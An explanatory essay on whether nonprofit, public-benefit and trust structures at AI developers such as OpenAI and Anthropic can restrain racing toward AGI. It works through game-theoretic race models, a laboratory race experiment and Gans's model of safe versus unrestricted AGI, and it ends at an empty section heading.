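# Can Socially Minded Governance Restrain the Development of AGI?

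## What is socially minded governance of AGI, and what is it meant to prevent?

Socially minded governance is an attempt to make an organisation serve the public by writing a social purpose into its legal structure, ranked above or alongside profit. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces both structures to the founders' worry that advanced AI could be dangerous and that the profit motive would not keep its makers careful.

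The technology they had in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in detail. OpenAI's 2018 Charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), ask whether an AI can match the range and skill of a well-educated adult, using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all definitions based on human ability, on the grounds that human ability is not really general either.

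The threshold for AGI matters when a promise depends on it. OpenAI once told investors that licences to its AGI would benefit its nonprofit and the rest of humanity, not them, so somebody would have had to decide when AGI had arrived. That decision is no easier now. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. But the economic problem behind socially minded governance arises with any AI powerful enough to hurt people who had no say in building it, whether or not it counts as AGI.

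### Why a developer may take too much risk

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Anthropic's account of its own structure, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, cites as examples factory pollution and the risks that banks create for the whole financial system. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain for terms that reflect what the deal costs them. The general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the harm it causes them.

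An example with invented figures shows how this affects a decision about safety. Suppose a company can release a new model now or spend six more months testing it. Releasing now earns an extra $1 billion but adds a probability p of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $50 billion, so releasing now is profitable for its owners on average whenever p × $50 billion is less than $1 billion, or p is below 2%. If the owners had to bear all the damage, releasing now would be profitable only for p below 0.1%. They accept twenty times the risk because they bear only one-twentieth of the harm.

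External benefits raise the level of risk that society should accept. If early release also brings $4 billion of value to patients and other people who never pay the company for it, the total gain is $5 billion, and society should accept a risk of up to 0.5%. The company's 2% is still too high, but it is now four times society's limit rather than twenty. The argument for restraint is therefore that companies move too fast only when the harm to outsiders, relative to the company's own loss, is greater than the benefit to outsiders, relative to the company's own gain. Anthropic thinks that AI may produce very large externalities of both kinds, from threats to humanity's survival to great improvements in health. The case for special governance is much weaker for anyone who thinks the catastrophic harms are far-fetched.

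*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts two reasons, from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, for wanting more than a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause. First, governments cannot write rules that catch every externality. Second, avoiding a harm is often cheaper than repairing it. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than scrubbing the smoke out of the air afterwards. Similar reasoning applies to withholding a dangerous AI model, because nobody can easily undo its release.

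### Who should restrain the developer?

There are three broad approaches, and each works on a different part of the calculation above.

Socially minded governance changes what the developer is trying to do. If directors have a duty, or at least permission, to consider the other $950 billion of damage, they may choose the extra six months of testing even though the owners would profit from skipping it. The restraint comes from people inside the organisation, who know the most about the model. That is also its weakness, because they depend on investors for money and on staff who may hold shares.

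A second approach leaves developers as ordinary companies and relies on markets and the courts to make carelessness expensive. Customers can refuse products they do not trust, and injured people can sue. In the example, a law might require the company to insure itself for a further $450 billion, at a premium that rose with the risk. Its owners would then accept a risk of only 0.2%. But no court can collect damages from a bankrupt company, and the worst accidents would bankrupt it. A variant spreads the company's shares among far more people, so that more of those who would be harmed are also owners.

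The remaining approach gives the decision to the state, which can license developers, forbid a release or build AGI in its own laboratories. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) makes the complaint that usually leads people to favor this approach. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, then decided alone whom to tell and what to do. The article argues that developers are responding sensibly to a system that rewards speed, not acting out of malice, and that a private company's good intentions are a poor substitute for public rules. But states have rivals and ambitions of their own. Newsday reported that Daniel Zingale, who convened a commission to advise OpenAI on its nonprofit, said AI was too important "to entrust to any one sector", including government.

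These approaches overlap in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic can face lawsuits and regulation like other companies, so the question is how much restraint a social purpose adds.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors in stock. Lawyers disagree about how far these directors may favour anyone else, but all of these arrangements push them towards the stockholders' financial interests. Founders who want a different result have used four legal devices, sometimes in combination.

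A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its purpose. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Jens Dammann calls this the non-distribution constraint. For tax-exempt charities, the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations* states that no earnings may go to any private shareholder or individual. The directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and typically only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them for breaching those duties. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, which makes it hard to raise the billions that frontier AI costs.

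OpenAI devised the capped-profit company to get round that problem. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership controlled by its nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, which was 100 for the first investors, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap limited the largest returns, which are the ones most worth racing for, but it did not weaken the incentive to seek profit below the cap. The cap was also very high. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a hundredfold return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

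A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than the stockholders' interests. Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, created its version in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. The law doesn't limit profits or how much of them the company can pay out. It also doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, so in practice it gives directors considerable freedom to favour the public but does little to make them do so. The first Delaware ruling on these directors' duties came only on July 29, 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court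 of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

The purpose trust is the most unusual of the four. In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustee neglects them. A purpose trust serves a stated goal and needs no such beneficiaries, so under Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reprints, the trust's terms or a court appoints an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to that goal. A purpose trust can hold voting power over a business without running it, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors.

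### One professed aim, different structures

The mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal the companies' different legal forms. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to its *Finding humour in AI* page. OpenAI's mission, according to its Charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own.) Anthropic's stated public benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

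The companies differ in how far the law backs their stated aims. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation whose legal form does not oblige its directors to weigh humanity's benefit against returns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) that also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a capped-profit company. Since October 2025, it has had a nonprofit foundation that controls a PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time.

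OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their missions into their certificates of incorporation, which set the terms on which a company exists. CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate goes further than the general law by requiring the board to consider only the mission, not the shareholders, on safety and security issues. A mission is easier to change if it is only in a charter or on a web page. In 2026, for example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles that focus less on a future AGI than the 2018 Charter did (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026).

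In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Lévesque (2026) compared the conduct of the three companies, which have similar aims but different legal forms. She concluded that all of them end up settling conflicts in favour of financial interest. This is serious evidence against the whole approach, but three companies are a small sample, and they also differ in many other ways, including their founders and sources of funding. All three also need enormous amounts of capital, so the comparison cannot show how a mission would fare under less financial pressure.

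### Three claims that people run together

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company tried to structure itself so that its incentives favoured a good outcome. It cites the cap on returns and a promise to help other developers late in the race instead of competing with them. The cap is supposed to restrain OpenAI, while the promise concerns how OpenAI and its rivals affect each other. Arguments for socially minded governance often shift between these two claims without distinguishing them, and tend to add a third about who reaches AGI first, though any of the three can be true when the others are false.

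The most modest aim is for the structure to keep its own developer careful. Anthropic hopes, for instance, that its trustees can ensure that the company's leaders check new models for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else. Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence that the structure works because, as Anthropic itself observes, public benefit and commercial success do not conflict on most days. Cases in which safety cost the company real money are stronger evidence. Critics usually expect the guardians of a mission to do too little in such cases. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* also raises the opposite danger, that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much and damage both the investors and the mission.

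A developer that stays careful may still lose the race to build AGI, and finishing second would not protect anyone from a careless winner. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore both tied their missions to staying in front. OpenAI's Charter says the company must be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argues that useful safety research requires building the most advanced models, and that commercial success pays for them. This strategy depends on a social purpose helping a developer compete, or at least not hindering it much. A social purpose might attract talented staff and wary customers, but it might equally deter investors or oblige the developer to turn down profitable work that its rivals will take. In the economist Joshua Gans's model of such a contest, the socially minded developer does not prevail.

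The last claim is that a careful developer makes its rivals safer, whether or not it wins. Anthropic calls its version a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practice so as not to fall behind. OpenAI's promise of help would instead remove a competitor. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and assist it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But a new developer with good intentions is also another competitor, and it may give everyone else a reason to hurry. The early history is discouraging, since *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* dates Silicon Valley's race to build and sell AI from the debut of ChatGPT in November 2022, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI when it released ChatGPT.

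## Why do developers race toward AGI that they think may be dangerous?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but all three companies kept developing AI. Externalities explain only part of this, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developers, who say they want to avoid it. Game theory helps explain why even a developer that counts the whole harm as its own might continue, since holding back may not prevent the catastrophe if a rival is going to go ahead anyway.

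### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

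If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, se/μ, equals the loss, 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). With two teams and μ = 1, full enmity (e = 1) leads both to choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With half as much enmity, both choose total safety (s = 1).

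Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects, since adding teams usually raises the danger in their model. OpenAI promises in its charter to help a safety-conscious rival, which amounts to a commitment to low enmity. But the model gives every team the same enmity, so it does not show what happens when one friendly team faces hostile ones.

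Their oddest result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about themselves. In the example with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. But the model makes the unusually harsh assumption that even the tiniest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that news about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Competitors cut corners when they learn that they are close, and feel less pressure to do so when they learn that they are far apart.

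### Why a bigger catastrophe may not slow the race

In Armstrong's model, fear of disaster still restrains developers somewhat, because each team weighs the extra risk it adds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which that fear doesn't restrain them at all. The paper is about preemption, which means reaching a technology first so that a rival no longer finds it worth developing or deploying.

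In a simplified version of the race, a developer has an AGI ready that will work with probability q and bring a prize V. If it fails, it causes a disaster in which every player loses D. A rival has an equally risky system ready. Deploying first is worth qV − (1 − q)D to the developer on average. Letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − q)D, because the developer loses D in a disaster whoever causes it. Deploying first is therefore better by qV, however large D is.

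Suppose AGI has a probability q = 0.8 of being safe, deploying it first is worth V = 100 to a developer if it is safe, and a disaster means a loss of D = 1,000 for that developer, whoever deploys. The developer's expected payoff is then −120 from deploying first and −200 from letting a rival do so. If D is 10,000, the payoffs are −1,920 and −2,000. Both are far worse, but deploying first is still better by 80, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

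This is a serious problem for socially minded governance, because a duty to consider the public raises the D that directors take into account, and a larger D does not change the result of this comparison. A company that ignored most of the damage and a nonprofit that counted all of it would both deploy.

The simplified version leaves out Tan's cost I of deploying and the share S of the prize that goes to the loser, which he puts near zero. It also holds q fixed, whereas Tan has it rise with time spent on safety research. Fixing q matters less than it might seem, because he derives his main results by comparing the players' payoffs at a single moment, which leaves out the benefit of waiting six months for a safer system.

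With the extra terms, going first beats coming second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q), but deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q). Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose that deploying costs $10 billion, a disaster would cost each side $1 trillion, q is 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. Then the players race once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, although deployment has a positive expected value only above $262.5 billion. If the disaster would cost each side $2 trillion, the lower threshold doesn't change but the upper one rises to $512.5 billion, so the region grows with the danger.

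Tan also considers a social planner who maximises the two players' combined welfare. The planner counts the disaster twice, once for each player, and waits until V exceeds (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q. With the original $1 trillion disaster, that threshold is $512.5 billion. So even a developer that refused to deploy at an expected loss would deploy too early. Tan's society includes only the two racers. Harm to anyone else would raise the planner's threshold further, unless benefits to outsiders offset it.

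A developer has a stronger incentive to race if it believes that it is safer than its rival. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of success. If a developer thinks that its own chance is 80% and its rival's is 70%, the premium in the example is $100 billion, and it would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. A larger D now speeds the developer up, so the people who worry most have the most reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

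If a developer is right that it is safer than its rivals, going first does lower the risk. But several rivals can each believe they are the safest, and hurrying may remove the safety advantage that justified it. A developer that thought a rival was safer would have a reason to stand aside, which is roughly the case that OpenAI's promise of help was meant for.

### Tan's two remedies

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes changing the payoffs in two ways.

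One is a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys, so it does not cancel out. If the loser gets none of the prize, a liability of 2D ($2 trillion in the example) makes the deployer wait for exactly the planner's threshold. Because a true catastrophe might leave no court to collect the money, Tan wants developers to post collateral beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his formula, the developer pays only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, so the figure of 2D does not apply exactly to the collateral.

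The scheme needs a certificate that reliably tracks safety and a regulator with power over every racer, but Tan's racers are sovereign states. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. He argues, correctly, that a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive, but it may help only slightly. In the example, a liability of $100 billion raises the point where racing begins from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion, whereas the planner would wait for $512.5 billion.

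His other remedy is to share the prize. Racers would fear coming second less if the loser could count on a large enough share. They would act as the planner would if that share were (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D), which is about 49% in the example and approaches half as the disaster gets worse. Tan suggests a treaty modelled on the windfall clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits. But the loser has to believe the promise. Tan's race is fierce because he assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else militarily and economically, and nobody could force such a winner to share. Prize-sharing looks more credible in a milder race, where the winner still has to obey courts.

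### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c.

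If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating brings an average gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also a loss of c. If c is smaller than the gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, neither has any reason to break a truce, so a big enough danger makes restraint stable. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, for example, the dividing line is c = 16.

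However large c is, it does not make restraint inevitable. If the rival has already accelerated, both countries suffer c whether or not the second country accelerates too. The term therefore cancels, as D does in Tan's game, and accelerating is again the better choice, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

Tan argues that the disagreement comes from timing, because countries in RAND's model choose before the race begins, while those in his model are already racing and take their rival's acceleration as given. The simplified game shows that the two models are mathematically compatible. The table gives the developer's average payoff when q = 0.8, V = 100 and D = 1,000, assuming two racers are equally likely to deploy first.

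| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0 | −200 |
| **Developer races** | −120 | −160 |

Tan's argument concerns the right-hand column, where racing is better, but racing is worse in the left-hand column. Tan in effect accepts this when he says, in discussing verification, that a developer that could confirm its rival was years from deployment would again ask whether deployment was worth the risk.

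The choice therefore depends on how sure a developer is that its rival will race. With the figures in the table, racing is better only if the developer thinks the chance is above 75%. If D is 10,000, it needs to be about 98% sure. The cancellation is exact only when the rival is certain to race. Otherwise, a bigger catastrophe favours restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the contest between states a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is harder to establish among many companies, where a single defector can restart the race.

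The two views predict different effects from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone. Tan expects it to make little difference unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, because D cancels out however high the estimate. In RAND's model, a warning shot could push c past the threshold at which a truce becomes stable, though the countries would still have to arrange one.

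A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. A reader replied that some leaders may value winning much more highly, since they may expect advanced AI to save them from ageing and death. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

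A truce also has to last, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime, and it requires some way to detect cheating. Tan points out that good monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, when a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

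Even a stable truce may not be very safe. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player decides how far to loosen its safety limits, and the loosest limits determine everyone's risk. A player with tighter limits than its rivals can therefore loosen them a little and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. As a result, all players end up with the same limits, and the player that most wants to win determines how tight those can be, whatever more cautious players prefer. When a small technical lead is almost sure to decide the contest, all the players abandon restraint, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they value victory.

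Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought it better to lose the war to the Nazis than to take any such chance. He later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely.

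### A race in the laboratory

All of these models assume rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how real people behaved in a similar contest. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Each player earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Finishing ahead earned a much larger prize of 100 points, or £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer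 a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time, with 64% in the group with the 10% maximum and 56% in each of the others. At the 90% maximum, two players could expect 59 points each if both always chose Safe, but only 6.8 if both always chose Unsafe. Many pairs therefore gave up most of what they could have earned. Still, their behaviour was not simply irrational, because a single Unsafe move against a player who always chose Safe could win the race by half a step at little risk.

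Neither of the two main predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

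The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but they give only regressions and a chart, not an overall percentage. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

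The experiment is limited evidence about how companies behave. The setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the experiment could not test whether a shared catastrophe cancels out. The players were anonymous individuals who competed for a few pounds and could not talk or make agreements, whereas AI companies have boards, investors, regulators and reputations, and compete for years against several rivals at once. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that players tended to copy their rival's last move, because people do the same in many other repeated games. Players copied safe moves as well as risky ones, and were more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had just played it.

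## Can a developer with a social mission beat profit-seeking rivals?

The models of racing described so far treat the prize for reaching AGI as a given number. The economist Joshua Gans works it out from what customers would pay, and finds that the prize is larger for a developer willing to sell a dangerous product. He took up the question after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, Gans asks whether the company's plan could have succeeded even if the world were exactly as its founders assumed, and answers with "a pretty definitive NO".

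### A deliberately favourable set-up

Gans makes several assumptions that favor the founders. He assumes that AGI is possible and dangerous, that developers can cheaply make a safe version with limits that prevent harm, and that some people will fund this version even though they could earn more elsewhere. Critics have disputed much of this, and some think no AGI could be safe. With these assumptions, Gans aims to show that the founders' plan would fail even if those critics were wrong.

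The harm in his model comes from unrestricted AGI. Some users would pay more for it than for a restricted version, while others don't care which they get. A profit-seeking developer can sell either version or both, whichever is most profitable.

The socially minded developer sells only safe AGI. It aims to keep the total amount of unrestricted AGI in use as low as possible, whoever supplies it. It must also break even, because its funders will give up profit but expect sales of safe AGI to pay for developing it.

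Developers first race to reach AGI and then, if more than one gets there, compete for customers. How hard each one races depends on what it expects to earn later, so it is easier to analyze the competition for customers first.

### What each developer can earn

This example uses invented figures, not Gans's. Suppose there are 100 users, who all value safe AGI at 6. Fifty of them value unrestricted AGI at 6, and the other fifty value it at 10. Once a developer has built AGI, serving another user costs nothing.

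A profit-seeking developer with no competitors does best by selling both versions, safe AGI at 6 and unrestricted AGI at 10. The first group buys the safe version and the second buys the unrestricted one, bringing in 800. Selling only unrestricted AGI would bring in 600 at a price of 6, when everyone buys, or 500 at a price of 10, when half do. So even a company that cares nothing about safety has a reason to offer a safe version, because it can then charge more to the people who want the unrestricted one.

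Economists call this price discrimination, and companies have long used limited products for it. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes manufacturers that deliberately reduce the quality of some of their goods so that they can sell them separately. In one example from McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007), Sharp sold a DVD player with a hidden control that worked on its better model. In Gans's model, safe AGI is the limited product, like Sharp's lesser DVD player.

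A socially minded developer with no competitors sells safe AGI to all 100 users at a price of 6 each and earns 600. It earns 200 less than the profit-seeking developer because it refuses to sell the second group the version they would pay extra for.

Now suppose the socially minded developer is already selling safe AGI when a profit-seeking rival enters the market with an unrestricted version, and the price of safe AGI falls to 4. The second group will pay up to 4 more for unrestricted AGI, so the rival can charge them 8 and earn 400. The socially minded developer keeps the first group and earns 200. The rival would not gain by competing for the first group too, because it would have to charge everyone less than 4 and would earn less than 400.

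These prices show only one moment in the competition. The socially minded developer could win every user by charging slightly less than 4, until the rival cut its own price in response. But the example follows the general pattern Gans describes, in which competition from safe AGI reduces what a company can earn from unrestricted AGI.

Competition also gives the rival a reason not to offer safe AGI. If both developers sold it, their versions would be interchangeable, and a price war could push the price towards zero. The second group will pay only 4 more for unrestricted AGI than for safe AGI, so the rival's price for unrestricted AGI would then fall towards 4 and its revenue towards 200. The rival therefore earns more by selling only the dangerous version, whereas a profit-seeking monopolist would sell both.

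### How the cost of development decides the race

Preemption works in this model if the socially minded developer develops AGI first and a rival then decides that competing is not worth the development cost. The table shows what each developer would have left after paying that cost, which is the same for both.

| Cost of development | Profit-seeking developer alone | Socially minded developer alone | Profit-seeking rival that enters second | Socially minded developer after the rival enters |
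|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 100 | −100 | −300 | −500 |
| 500 | 300 | 100 | −100 | −300 |
| 300 | 500 | 300 | 100 | −100 |

At a cost of 700, only the profit-seeking developer can cover its costs. The socially minded one would lose 100 even if it had the whole market to itself, so its funders would not get all their money back.

A cost of 500 gives the plan its best chance. If the socially minded developer finishes first, it makes a surplus of 100, and a rival that entered would lose 100, so the rival stays out and nobody sells unrestricted AGI. But Gans thinks the socially minded developer probably won't finish first. If extra spending speeds up development, it can spend at most 100 more without breaking its constraint, while the profit-seeking developer could spend up to 300 more. The profit-seeking developer can therefore outspend its competitor with a little over 100 and still keep almost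 200 in profit.

If AGI costs 300 to develop, finishing first doesn't help the socially minded developer. The rival can still enter and earn 400, for a profit of 100, while the socially minded developer earns 200 and loses 100. A socially minded developer that expects this has no reason to develop AGI. Gans thinks entry is the more likely case, and concludes that a socially minded developer that expects competition should not try very hard to win.

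The example suggests that the socially minded developer could keep the rival out by convincingly threatening to give safe AGI away. If safe AGI were free, the rival could charge the second group only 4 and would earn 200, which is less than the 300 it spent. The developer could then go on charging 6 as long as no rival tested the threat. But the threat is hard to make believable, because once the rival had entered and spent its 300, giving safe AGI away would cost the developer its remaining revenue without driving the rival out. Publishing the safe version for anyone to copy would make the giveaway irreversible, but it would also end the revenue that was meant to repay the funders, and people with their own copy might find a way to remove the limits.

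### Why competing afterwards does not reduce the harm

In the example, a socially minded developer that offers a safe alternative does no good by its own measure. Fifty people use safe AGI and fifty use unrestricted AGI, whether or not the profit-seeking developer has this competitor. Competition does lower the price everyone pays by 2.

Gans goes further and argues that competition increases the use of unrestricted AGI, because the profit-seeking company lowers its price. Suppose the example also includes ten people who want AGI only for something the safe version would refuse to do, and who would pay 8 for it. A profit-seeking monopolist would not lower its price for them, because cutting the price of unrestricted AGI from 10 to 8 would reduce its total revenue from 800 to 780. But once competition has pushed the price to 8, all ten buy, and the number of people using unrestricted AGI rises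 from fifty to sixty. These ten, whom the higher price had kept out, are among the people a safety-minded funder would worry about most.

That leaves the socially minded developer without a useful option. Charging a high price changes nothing, while charging a low price makes its rival cut prices too, so more people use unrestricted AGI. Even if safe AGI is free, the second group is still willing to pay 4 for the unrestricted version, and the rival will sell at any price above zero because extra copies cost it nothing.

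To win these users over, the developer would have to pay them. Slightly more than 4 each would make the second group prefer safe AGI even if unrestricted AGI were free. But the developer can't easily tell the groups apart, and everyone would claim to belong to the second. Paying all 100 users would cost more than 400, on top of the cost of development.

This may help explain a change between the two versions of Gans's paper. In the abstract of the November 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he wrote that the socially minded developer "has neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI once it is competing with profit-seeking companies. In the *Management Science* version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), the developer can do so, but only "at a prohibitive financial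 cost". Gans also changed his claim that the developer "cannot preempt" profit-seeking companies, writing instead that, because of that cost, it "does not" preempt them.

Both abstracts open by stating that the paper "robustly concludes that it cannot", but the later wording makes the result depend on a funder's budget. In the example with a development cost of 300, converting all the users of unrestricted AGI would take about 700, or 14 for each of the fifty people. A funder who had to break even could never pay that, but one who believed that each of those people might cause a disaster could find it well worth the money.

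### Funders who want their money back

Much of the argument therefore depends on the break-even constraint. In the example, a profit-seeking monopolist earns 200 more than a socially minded one, whatever development costs. A non-repayable grant of slightly more than 200 would let the socially minded developer match anything its rival could profitably spend on speed. It could then win the race and keep the rival out if development cost 500 or 700, but not if it cost 300, because the rival would enter anyway. Gans's pessimism about the race depends on funders needing repayment, while his pessimism about what happens afterward depends on AGI being cheap enough for a second company to build.

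OpenAI's history suggests that the assumption about funders is realistic, and perhaps generous. Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) recounts that OpenAI began in 2015 on donations, adopted its capped-profit structure in 2019, and later announced that its mission would need far more capital. The company explained, in a statement that the economist Brad DeLong reprinted, that the most advanced AI would keep needing more computing power. The investors who supplied the money wanted much more than to break even, so they were far less patient than the funders Gans imagines.

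Gans anticipated the objection that OpenAI already seemed to be winning, and answered that it was too early to judge his prediction because nobody had developed AGI yet. A better answer is that OpenAI's lead didn't test the prediction, because by 2023 OpenAI was spending billions of dollars from Microsoft, and the developer in the model has no such investors.

A government or a very rich donor could still supply the grant, but whether they should depends on more than which developer would win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies to competing developers. It finds that subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes everyone safer, but that subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

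### Whether the winner can keep its lead

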